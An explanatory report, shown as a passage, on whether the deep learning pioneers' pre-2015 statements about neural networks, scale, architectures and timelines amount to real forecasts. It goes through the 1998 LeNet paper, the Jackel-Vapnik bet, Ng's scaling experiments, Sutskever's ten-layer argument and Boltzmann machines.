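# What the pioneers of deep learning predicted before 2015, and their later reputation for foresight

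## Neural networks, their champions, and the parts of a forecast

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the connections inside a large artificial neural network. Today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers all use it. For much of the period between 1970 and 2010, most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end, but a fairly small number of researchers kept working on them. These pioneers of deep learning now have a reputation for having foreseen modern AI.

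*Neural Net Worth*, a June 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM, described Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as "academic heretics who turned out to be right". The magazine belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that was about to present the three with its Turing Award. In the profile, Bengio said that "it might take a very long time before we reach human-level AI", and LeCun said that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. OpenAI released ChatGPT three and a half years later. The three had plainly been right that neural networks would work, but whether they also foresaw what would make the networks work, what the networks would do and when is a separate question. Answering it requires some knowledge of how the networks function.

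### What a neural network does

In ordinary software a person writes down the steps and the computer carries them out, much as a cook follows a recipe. (The comparison is from the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a popular account of the work behind Hinton's Nobel.) Nobody writes down the steps by which a neural network recognises a cat. The network consists of many simple units, or neurons. Each one takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … computes

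y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where f is a simple fixed function. Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides from about 2017, drew a common kind, the rectified linear neuron, in which f leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero.

A weight is the strength of one connection between units. A large positive weight means that activity in one unit raises activity in the next, while a negative weight means that it lowers it. A network's weights hold everything it has learned. The units are arranged in layers, and "deep" just means that there are many layers. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer gives a probability for each of the ten digits.

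At the start the weights are random and so are the answers. One way to improve them, which Hinton's slides present as the inefficient one, is to pick a single weight, change it slightly, measure how well the network now does on a set of examples, and keep the change if it helped. Backpropagation reaches the same end much faster:

1. Run an example through the network and compare the output with the right answer. The gap is the error, E.
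2. For each weight w in the last layer, calculate the gradient ∂E/∂w, meaning how much the error would change if that weight rose a little.
3. Use those results to calculate the gradients one layer further back, by the chain rule of school calculus, and carry on to the first layer.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error: the new w is w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.
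5. Repeat with further examples, thousands or billions of times.

In a network with 60 million weights, trial and error would need 60 million separate measurements to decide on one small change to each weight. Backpropagation calculates all of these changes with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, also reported that the "hidden" units between input and output came to represent important features of the task, so no person had to choose those features in advance. Their paper made the basic idea popular, though Understanding AI points out that they were not the first to find it.

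Reading digits this way is supervised learning, because someone has labeled every training image with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels and the network has to find regularities by itself. An early example is the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1985. Training adjusts its weights so that, when it runs freely, it is likely to produce patterns like the examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't fit neatly into either category. They assign probabilities to the next word of a text, and although nobody labels the text, the word that actually comes next serves as the right answer. Anyone judging an old forecast that "unsupervised learning" would win therefore has to check what the forecaster meant by the term.

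"Recurrent" describes how a network is wired and has nothing to do with whether its training data is labelled. In a feedforward network, signals travel one way, from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back, so the result of one step feeds into the next. This lets it process a sentence word by word while keeping some information about the earlier words. A convolutional network, LeCun's speciality, applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image. In their 2015 review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credited convolutional networks with breakthroughs in images and video, and recurrent networks with progress on text and speech.

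### From the perceptron to 2026

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory described the perceptron, a learning machine with a single layer of adjustable weights, in a 1957 report, and the press made large claims for it the next year. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of what such machines could compute. Many researchers took the book as proof that all neural networks were useless. "It didn't actually say that," Hinton told Communications of the ACM, "but that's how the community interpreted the book." Networks with several layers looked more promising, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train them efficiently.

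Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that could store patterns and restore damaged ones. It had 30 units and 435 connections. He also tried 100 units, but that was too much for his computer. Backpropagation followed in 1986. By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with LeCun's networks, which at one point read more than a tenth of all the cheques deposited in the United States.

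Then progress stalled. The networks of the time could not handle larger and more complicated images, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of sorting data into classes. Hinton acknowledged in his slides that they switched because the other methods worked better on datasets of modest size. "Oh dear!" he wrote. "Neural networks wiped out again." The results available in the 1990s supported the sceptics.

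In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero, Yee Whye Teh and Ruslan Salakhutdinov revived neural network research with unsupervised pretraining. They trained a stack of Boltzmann machines one layer at a time, which gave the connections a better starting point for later training. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia had designed for video games, and the quality of the results surprised him.

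The turning point came in 2012. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, in a contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's team had assembled at Princeton and Stanford. The contest set had 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. AlexNet put the correct label among its five best guesses 85 per cent of the time, ten percentage points better than the winner of 2011. Its design differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it was much larger. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

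In 2017 a team made up mostly of Google researchers published the Transformer. It drops recurrence and relies on attention, a mechanism that calculates how much each word in a passage should count towards the representation of every other word. The language models behind ChatGPT and its successors are Transformers, and the largest can have more than a trillion parameters. As of late 2026, such models hold conversations, write software, reason through problems in steps and carry out tasks as agents. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, stresses that several of these skills first appeared as by-products of training and that engineers refined them only afterwards. As for the pioneers' standing, KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) includes a photograph of Hinton at the US Capitol on 16 September, just after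 he spoke at an AI briefing for senators.

### Who the pioneers are

Seven people matter most here. Hinton, born in London in 1947, took a first degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in AI. He spent most of his career at the University of Toronto and worked for Google for ten years until 2023. LeCun did a year of postdoctoral research under Hinton and moved to Bell Labs in 1988. He later became chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta, and has since left to start a company. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s and in 2000 wrote "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", a forerunner of today's systems. Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, is a researcher and a historian of the field. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he traced much of the relevant work to before 2000.

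The other three are younger or came to the subject by other routes. Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Capacity quoted him as saying he was the first to call Hinton the "Godfather of Deep Learning". The Computer History Museum also lists Sutskever as a co-inventor of sequence-to-sequence learning. He left Google in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, and Fortune reported in 2023 that he played a key role there in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Shane Legg won a prize for a thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence" and, according to TIME, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

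ACM (2019) gave Hinton, LeCun and Bengio the $1 million 2018 Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs", and noted that by the early 2000s they were among a small group still committed to neural networks. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield for "foundational discoveries and inventions". Both awards were for what the winners found or built, and neither citation mentions prediction. The language around the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering comes slightly closer to crediting foresight. The prize, which went to Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield, LeCun and three others, celebrates "engineering visionaries", according to the Engineering Council's *2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize honours machine learning champions* (2025).

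### Forecasts and research bets

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, recorded beforehand and specific enough to turn out right or wrong. A research bet is a decision to work on an approach. The person who makes it hopes the approach will work, and is often convinced that it will, but need not have predicted anything in particular. If the approach succeeds, people can easily mistake the bet for a forecast in hindsight.

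Wright interviewed Hinton for *The Wilson Quarterly* in 1983, at the time of the bet. Hinton was then advocating massive parallelism, which meant machines with vast numbers of simple units working at once. Like most people in AI that year, Wright assumed that somebody would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Language models instead learn the meanings from huge amounts of text. Wright now thinks that their power was implicit in Hinton's approach, "but only in a vague way", and doubts that even Hinton had the whole picture. A journalist's impression forty years later is weak evidence of what Hinton privately thought, but it does show how a person could champion the winning approach without describing what it would produce.

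In an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that he had planned to write his thesis on a system called LUDWIG, short for Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar. The idea closely resembles what language models became, but the plan doesn't show that he predicted such a system would work, let alone when or at what size. He also gave this account long after the fact.

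Some bets succeed for reasons that the people making them did not foresee. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opened the company's GPUs to general computing in 2006 with scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. According to Understanding AI, he was not thinking specifically about neural networks, which became the product's most important use. Li was hardly thinking about them either when she built ImageNet, and her first reaction when one won her contest was disbelief. In the 1980s, Hinton and Sejnowski were convinced that the Boltzmann machine had to be how the brain works. They thought it might win them the Nobel Prize in medicine, as Hinton recalled in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded on 6 December 2024. He won the physics prize instead, and most neural networks now learn by backpropagation rather than by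 the Boltzmann machine's method.

Spending forty years on an unpopular idea is some evidence of belief in the general approach. Hinton more or less says so in his Nobel Prize interview, where he remarks that to work in such a field "you have to be confident that you are right". But the evidence is imprecise, because it can be sensible to pursue an idea that will probably fail if success would be valuable and few others are working on it. Hinton's advice to young researchers allows for this, since he tells them to hold on to an unorthodox idea until they have worked out why it is wrong, and adds that most such ideas are wrong. Working on neural networks for decades also doesn't show when someone expected them to succeed. For all his confidence in the method, Hinton said in the same interview, "I always thought superintelligence was a long way off".

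### Five components and a scoring rule

Foreseeing modern AI required being right about several things, and a person could easily be right about one and wrong about another. Most of the pioneers' claims concern five components of such a forecast.

| Component | What there was to foresee | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Whether networks that learn from examples would overtake hand-written rules | They did, in speech and images between 2009 and 2012, then in translation and most of AI |
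| Scale | Whether more data, computing power and connections would be enough, and how much more it would take | Networks grew from 60,000 parameters in 1998 to 60 million in 2012 and later past a trillion, with large gains in ability |
| Architecture | Which network design and training method would win | Convolutional networks trained on labelled images in 2012; Transformers trained to predict text after 2017; backpropagation in both |
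| Language | What machines would do with language, and how they would acquire it | Models trained to predict the next word came to converse and write software, with no dictionary or grammar built in |
| Dates | When these things, and human-level AI, would arrive | Images in 2012, ChatGPT in 2022; for human-level AI the answer depends on each forecaster's definition |

The scoring rule requires a record of who made each statement, when, in what words, with what deadline and probability, and what then happened. A recent forecast by Legg is an example of a complete entry. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg gives even odds that by 2028 there will be a minimal form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. People could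 disagree about what "most" and "typically" mean, but the forecast is specific enough to check at the end of 2028.

Hinton's slides contain the more usual sort of statement. Under the heading "Some things that will be coming soon" he listed neural networks reading most medical images, and really smart personal assistants that "will know how to hold a conversation". The assistants arrived. "Soon", however, is not a deadline. A statement without one can earn credit for direction and none for timing, and it cannot count as a miss merely because the event is late. (Both examples date from after 2014, the last year whose statements count towards the pioneers' score, and serve only as illustrations.)

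The usual measure of a forecast with stated odds is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way, so on its own it earns little praise or blame. This report does not convert words such as "likely" or "might" into percentages, because doing so afterwards would let the outcome influence the number.

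A statement counts neither for nor against a forecaster if it is so vague that two careful readers who know the outcome could disagree about whether it came true. An undated document gets the latest date its contents allow, which is the least favorable assumption for a successful prediction. Even sincere memories count as testimony rather than forecasts because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once it is known. Memories that don't flatter the person recalling them, such as Hinton's admission about superintelligence, deserve somewhat more trust.

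The credit a correct prediction deserves also depends on its date. Someone who said in 1983 that neural networks would beat symbolic rules was contradicting nearly the whole field. By 2013 anyone who had read the ImageNet results could say it, so predicting the right approach deserves less credit from then on. For language and human-level AI, the end of 2014 was still early, about two and a half years before the Transformer and nearly eight before ChatGPT, so a specific and correct prediction about either from that year would still have been impressive.

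## Whether learning, data and computing power would be enough

The pioneers' most successful claim was that large networks trained on plenty of data would beat systems designed by hand. They published this long before 2012, when few computer scientists agreed, so it deserves most of the possible credit for foresight about the general approach. Their record on scale is weaker, because before 2012 they rarely wrote down how much more data and computing power the method needed. By one account, two of the best-known pioneers disagreed about whether to pursue scale at all.

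### The Bell Labs papers

In the 1990s, programs for reading handwriting usually had two parts. A feature extractor, which engineers mostly built by hand, reduced each image to a short list of measurements, and a general-purpose classifier learned to sort the lists. Most of the work went into the extractor, and engineers had to redo it for every new problem. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner proposed letting a network learn the features too, directly from the pixels. Their main message was that people could build better systems by "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics". They credited the change to cheap computers with fast arithmetic, large databases of examples, and learning methods that could handle raw images.

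Much of this described the present. The group already had networks reading several million cheques a day and was recommending more of what worked for it. One sentence did predict that the networks' advantage "will become more striking as training databases continue to increase in size". LeCun, Jackel and colleagues had published almost the same sentence in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* in 1995, among the conclusions they thought likely to hold for some time.

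The passage around that remark is about speed and memory, so the remark is not a prediction of AlexNet. Its claim is that, given plenty of data, many methods reach respectable accuracy, and neural networks then run faster and take up less space than methods that have to store their training examples. This came true, but it is a smaller claim than that networks would become more accurate than all other methods.

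Their experiments also gave little reason to think that size alone would help. The test was to read digits from MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that the group had assembled from US government data. In the table, "plain" networks have no built-in knowledge of images, and their weight counts are calculated from their layer sizes.

| Network | Adjustable weights | Error on test digits |
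|---|---|---|
| Plain, 300 hidden units | about 240,000 | 4.7% |
| Plain, 1,000 hidden units | about 800,000 | 4.5% |
| Plain, hidden layers of 300 and 100 | about 270,000 | 3.05% |
| Plain, hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 | about 940,000 | 2.95% |
| LeNet-1 (convolutional) | 2,600 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 (convolutional) | 17,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional, extra distorted examples) | 60,000 | 0.8% |

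More than tripling the size of a plain network cut the error rate by a fifth of a percentage point or less. A convolutional network with only 2,600 weights beat all four plain networks, and larger convolutional networks did better still. A support vector machine with no built-in knowledge of images matched LeNet-4's error rate of 1.1%, but needed far more computation. A reader in 1998 could reasonably have concluded from these results that a good design mattered more than a big network. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition", which reported them, also insisted that every learning method needs at least some prior knowledge of its task.

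They did expect networks to grow. Their reasoning started from a rule of thumb for the gap between a network's error on new examples and its error on the examples it trained on:

E_test − E_train ≈ k(h/P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the network (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. With α at 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many examples. More capacity widens the gap, so the designer should match the size of the network to the amount of data. LeCun and colleagues wrote that LeNet-1 suited the technology of 1989 and LeNet-5 that of 1998, and that better computers would allow larger networks, which would need larger training sets. They were right that all three would grow, but they gave no figure for how much growth the method would need before it could handle ordinary photographs.

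Ten years later, LeCun made a more sweeping claim. In *End-to-End Learning*, a set of slides from September 2008, he asked how much prior structure an intelligent system needs and answered, "The more intelligent, the less prior structure" (LeCun, 2008). Computer vision still depended on hand-designed features then, and AlexNet was four years away. The claim is too general to score on its own, but together with the 1998 paper it shows that LeCun consistently and publicly held an unpopular view that has held up well.

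### The bet between Jackel and Vapnik

In March 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, who both co-wrote the 1995 digit paper, made a written bet over their disagreement about neural networks. Jackel headed the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs, and Vapnik was the leading proponent of support vector machines. They bet dinners, and LeCun signed as witness.

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks work well on large datasets, meaning that they would have a theory with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, though he would also win if he found the theory himself. Vapnik then bet that by 2005 nobody sensible would be using neural networks essentially like those of 1995, and Jackel bet against him.

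The first wager concerned a puzzle in the learning theory of the time, according to which a network with more weights than training examples should overfit, meaning that it memorises the examples and does badly on anything new. Yet one plain network in the 1995 paper had about 123,300 weights and only 60,000 training examples, and it misread 1.6% of new digits once the researchers had straightened the slant of the writing. LeCun and colleagues, Vapnik among them, called this "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that because the weights start out small, the network behaves at first like a much simpler one and grows more complicated only as training goes on. In a 1995 essay about refereeing papers for the field's main conference, the statistician Leo Breiman also asked why networks with so many parameters don't overfit, and why backpropagation doesn't get stuck in a poor solution. *The paper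 that killed deep learning theory*, a later essay on the same puzzle, points out that if the standard bounds were tight, a network with even 100,000 parameters should be useless on new data.

Jackel lost because nobody had produced such a theory by 2000, and theorists still had no conclusive one two decades later. Vapnik had bet that nobody would be using neural networks in 2005, and he lost because some people still were. Banks had put them into cheque readers, and in 2004 LeCun and two colleagues had published a convolutional network for recognising objects. Vapnik was closer to the truth about the networks' popularity, since by 2005 most machine learning researchers had moved on, many of them to his own method, and only a few groups had kept working on neural networks.

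Jackel's loss is the more interesting one for judging foresight. He correctly predicted that big networks had a future, but he expected people to accept them once someone could explain why they worked. Instead, a contest result that nobody could fully explain persuaded the field.

### How far short the computers and datasets were

Hinton described the bet in a 2012 lecture for his online course and said that both men had been wrong. In his view, the computers of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also started their deep networks with weights that were too small, so the training signal died out on its way back through the layers. He did not think the networks had been held back by the missing theory or by any flaw of their own.

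Hinton's figures hold up fairly well. The set of postcode digits that the Bell Labs group used around 1990 had 7,064 training examples, and the ImageNet contest set, with 1.4 million images, was about 200 times larger. It was only 23 times larger than MNIST, though each photograph also contains far more information than a digit. AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5. Hinton's statement is a good diagnosis, but it does not count as a forecast because he made it in the year of AlexNet, when the results were coming in.

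A researcher who had said in 1990 that the method needed a thousand times more computing power would deserve a great deal of credit. The closest the Bell Labs group came was when LeCun and colleagues wrote that they had been "starved for training data" with the postcode set and that a larger set would give much better results. They were right, and they tested it by moving to 60,000 examples, but the shortage they described was perhaps tenfold and they had already fixed it. The 1998 paper similarly notes that a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have taken weeks to train in 1989 and by then took two or three days on a single 200 MHz processor. Neither paper says that another thousandfold increase would change what the method could do. Legg later extrapolated the growth of computing power, but he used it to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

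One early statement about the number of neurons needed came from Minsky, the best-known critic of the perceptron. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* reproduces a passage from a 1981 profile in which he looked back on the idea of a machine that would organise itself like a nervous system. He had concluded that either it was a bad idea or "it would take thousands or millions of neurons", which he couldn't afford to build. In the same collection, Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, recalls that he gave up on neural networks in the 1980s for lack of computing power. Many people knew that the machines were too small, but the pioneers, unlike Minsky and Norvig, kept working on neural networks anyway.

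LeCun's later remarks suggest that he carried on without knowing that scale would be enough. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, he says he was kept going by "a sort of heuristic belief" that neural networks would win in the end. He had some evidence, because convolutional networks always held the best scores on MNIST. During those years his group worked out several techniques for making networks competitive on modest amounts of data. In a quotation collected in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, LeCun says that "all of this is rendered moot" by lots of data and very large networks on very fast computers. Someone confident of that in advance would probably have spent less time on the techniques and more on collecting the data, which in the end came from Li's team.

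### Ng, Bengio and the Stanford experiments

Among the seven pioneers, Ng has the clearest record of betting on scale before 2012. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng (2024) recalls that Bengio advised him around 2008 not to bet on scaling and to concentrate on inventing algorithms.

This is one man's memory sixteen years later, and it flatters him. Bengio's own writing from the period is some help in checking it. In 2007 he and LeCun published a chapter called "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI". Despite its title, which seems to contradict the advice, they called for new algorithms that could learn very complicated functions. They argued mainly for depth, because a deep network can represent some functions with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one, and a smaller network should need fewer examples. Given these views, Bengio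 might well have told a younger colleague to work on algorithms first. By 2013 he had listed scaling up to much larger models and datasets among the field's main challenges, so if he did give the advice, he had changed his emphasis within about five years.

Bengio did pay attention to data. He co-wrote the 1998 paper that contains the sentence about growing databases. With LeCun, Vapnik and others, he also wrote an undated AT&T abstract, *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, which notes that only a few learning algorithms can cope with very large numbers of samples. He most likely thought scale was useful but did not expect the next advance to come from it. His writing is consistent with Ng's story but does not confirm that the conversation took place.

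Ng's own belief rested on experiments, which makes it easier to assess. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, asked which parts of an image recogniser matter most. Their procedure went like this:

1. Cut small random patches, usually 6 pixels by 6, out of unlabelled images. Adjust each patch for brightness and contrast, and optionally "whiten" the whole set, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels.
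2. Have a learning algorithm find K recurring features in the patches. They tried four algorithms. The simplest was K-means, which just sorts the patches into K clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a feature.
3. Slide the features across each labelled image and add up the responses in each quarter of it, which gives 4K numbers per image.
4. Train a simple linear classifier on those numbers.

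They then varied one thing at a time, with the number of features, K, ranging from 100 to 1,600. Accuracy generally rose with K for all four algorithms. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, K-means reached 77.9% with 1,600 features. With 4,000 it reached 79.6%, which beat every published result, including 78.9% for a two-layer convolutional network and 71.0% for a three-layer Boltzmann machine. On NORB, a set of images of objects, the same method reached 97.2%. Moving the features across the image two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points, about as much as a poor choice of algorithm did.

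Ng presented the chart of accuracy against the number of features (K) at a meeting in 2010. In his 2024 letter he calls it the biggest single reason he pushed to start Google Brain and made scaling up its first goal. But the experiment was rather different from what people now mean by scaling. It varied the number of features in networks with one layer, and even the largest version had only about 430,000 weights in its feature layer (4,000 features, each covering 36 pixels in three colours). On a dataset with just 100 labelled examples per category the method reached 51.5% accuracy, and Coates and colleagues concluded that it works best with large labelled training sets.

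Others drew the opposite lesson from the same results. The blog post *NIPS 2010* (December 2010) nicknamed the work "The Deep Learning Killer" because a single layer of clusters had beaten the deep networks, which was a fair reading at the time. In the workshop version, Coates and colleagues said that simple factors like the number of features "may be as important" as the algorithm or the depth, and within a few months, by 2011, they had strengthened this to "more important". Ng took the result to mean that bigger models of any kind would do better. The data only partly supported this, but he was right, and he acted on it.

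A set of Ng's slides from about 2012, titled *Deep learning* like the later review, describes his next project. His team at Google trained a network with 1.15 billion parameters on 10 million images from YouTube, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for a week. On a version of ImageNet with more than 20,000 categories, the slides report 19.2% accuracy, against 9.5% for the best earlier method and 0.005% for guessing. They call large numbers of features "critical" and say that algorithms able to handle many of them have a big advantage. The slides clearly favoured scale while the idea was still controversial, but they made no numerical predictions. Ng's letter says that a team of his at Baidu found "a few years later" that performance follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and nobody could calculate in advance what a larger model would gain without a rule like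 that.

Size was also not the only thing that mattered. AlexNet, rather than the Google network, changed researchers' minds, even though it had about a twentieth as many parameters.

### Sutskever's ten-layer argument

By the end of 2014 Sutskever was making the boldest case for scale of any of the seven. He had trained a network to generate text in 2011 and had just published a translation system, which he presented at the main neural network conference that December. He told the audience that with a very big dataset and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". He set out the reasoning at more length in an essay dated 8 January 2015, eight days too late to count towards his score but plainly the same argument. As Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, explains it, the argument runs as follows:

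1. A human neuron fires no more than about 100 times a second.
2. People can recognise an object, a face or an emotion in about a tenth of a second.
3. In that time a neuron can fire only about ten times, so the brain must do these tasks in about ten steps.
4. A layer of an artificial network performs one such step. A large network with ten layers can therefore do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, if its connections have the right values.
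5. The network need not be impossibly large, because the brain isn't.
6. Given a large enough set of labelled examples, backpropagation will find good values for the connections, and the network will also work on new examples.

The arithmetic about neurons is fine as a rough estimate. The comparison between a layer and a step in the brain is weaker, because it assumes that an artificial neuron can do about as much as a real one. Sutskever acknowledged this, calling the idea "a plausible hypothesis" and "not scientific fact", since real neurons might be much more or much less powerful.

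The number ten also has less to do with the brain than the argument implies. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, an undated report of talks by Sutskever and his Google colleague Jeff Dean, says that eight to ten layers worked well in practice and that there was little theory behind the choice. In the essay itself, Sutskever defines his networks as having 10 to 20 layers, says that the best object recognisers have 20 to 25, and then proposes 50 layers to match human performance. If ten steps were sufficient, it is odd that the best systems already needed twice as many. The useful part of the argument is the claim that a network of moderate depth and feasible size exists for each of these tasks, which was correct for vision.

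Training may fail to find such a network even though one exists. In a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever said that no mathematical theorem explains why the training method should succeed, "and yet it does". He also recalled that in the early 2000s people widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers, and that attempts had failed because researchers set the random starting weights at the wrong scale. His essay also contains a counterexample to his slogan. He had tried to train networks on parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. He succeeded with 25 bits and with 29, but never with 31, although a network that computes the parity of 31 bits certainly exists.

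A mathematical argument supports the claim about new examples. A network with N parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take at most 2^(32N) different forms. By a theorem that Sutskever credits to Leslie Valiant, a network's error on new data will be close to its error on the training set once the number of training examples exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible networks by a small factor. So about 32N examples are enough to rule out serious overfitting, or about 4N if only four bits of each parameter matter.

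AlexNet, which Sutskever helped to build, had 60 million parameters. By this formula it would have needed 1.9 billion training images, or 240 million on the generous assumption, but the contest set had 1.4 million. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one. But it means the theorem can't explain why AlexNet worked, so the mystery that Breiman and the Bell Labs group had written about in 1995 remained unsolved.

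*Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), a set of University of Toronto course slides adapted from Sutskever's own, lists the conditions for guaranteed success: the network, the set of labelled examples and the money for GPUs must all be large enough. The word "enough" makes the claim impossible to disprove, because any failure can be blamed on the network being too small. Sutskever also weakened the guarantee in his essay, where he admitted that nobody can tell ahead of time whether a deep network will solve a given problem and said in his summary only that the network "probably will" succeed. *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), an interview with him from August 2015, has the similarly qualified heading "How to almost necessarily succeed".

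Sutskever deserves substantial credit for arguing, in the strongest terms, that size and data were nearly all that mattered. In 2014 many researchers accepted that deep networks could label photographs, but few would have gone that far, and the next decade's results supported him. He gets less credit for scope, because his argument covers only things people do in a tenth of a second, with labelled examples to learn from. Writing an essay or a program takes a person much longer, and the models that now do both learned mostly from unlabelled text. In January 2015 Sutskever described learning without labels as "completely mysterious and incomprehensible".

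Sutskever returned to the subject ten years later, when the same conference gave the translation paper one of its two Test of Time awards for 2024. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) scheduled the presentation for 13 December. Going through his old slides, Sutskever said that the ten-layer hypothesis had depended on artificial and biological neurons being at least roughly similar, and that he had chosen ten layers because that was what people then knew how to train. He said one could charitably argue that the guarantee had held. He also thought the approach was reaching a limit. Computing power was still growing, but the supply of data was not, because there is only one internet, so pretraining as the field then practised it would end.

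## Which architectures and training methods they expected to win

The pioneers were less successful at picking architectures and training methods than at recognizing the promise of large networks. LeCun backed convolutional networks, the design that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. But Hinton, who helped popularize the backpropagation that nearly all large networks now use, spent much of his career looking for an alternative to it. The pioneers rarely predicted explicitly that a design would win, so the record consists mostly of what they chose to work on and what they claimed for it.

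### Boltzmann machines

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, described a network whose units are either on (1) or off (0) and whose connections have the same weight in both directions. Some units are visible and hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and the rest are hidden. Every pattern of ons and offs has an energy,

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum covers every connected pair. The units switch on and off at random, with a bias towards patterns of low energy. If the network runs for long enough, the probability of finding it in a given pattern is proportional to e^(−E).

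Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, described training as two alternating phases:

1. Hold a training example on the visible units and update the hidden ones until the network settles. Wherever two connected units are both on, raise the weight between them slightly.
2. Let all the units run freely. Wherever two connected units are both on, lower the weight between them slightly.

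Over many repetitions, the network becomes more likely to produce patterns like the examples. The rule appealed to Hinton because each connection needs only information available at its own two ends. Backpropagation needs a separate backward pass, which he thought implausible in a brain. In 1989, three years after the backpropagation paper, his *Deterministic Boltzmann Learning Performs Steepest Descent in Weight-Space* described a faster variant of the Boltzmann machine as more biologically plausible than backpropagation.

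Even if Hinton was right about the biology, that gave engineers no reason to choose a training method. A large Boltzmann machine takes a very long time to settle, and the problem gets worse as the weights grow during training. Hinton (2024), in *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, called the machines "a wonderful romantic idea" but "much too slow". In 2012, the year of AlexNet, he and Salakhutdinov were still improving the training of versions with many hidden layers, in *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*.

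### Deep belief networks

Seventeen years after the original Boltzmann machine, Hinton found a version that was fast enough to use. A restricted Boltzmann machine has no connections between its hidden units, so they settle in a single step once the visible units are set to an example. A shortcut called contrastive divergence replaces the long run without data. The network uses the hidden units to reconstruct the example, then updates the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. Each weight changes in proportion to how often its two units are both on with the real data minus how often they are both on with the reconstruction.

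A single hidden layer can't build up from edges to shapes to objects, but networks with many layers had a reputation for being almost impossible to train. In a 2007 chapter, excerpted on a Simon Fraser University course page, LeCun and Bengio gave the common explanation that training from random weights often gets trapped in "poor local minima or plateaus", places where no small change to the weights helps much. They presented Hinton's new layer-by-layer method as the solution.

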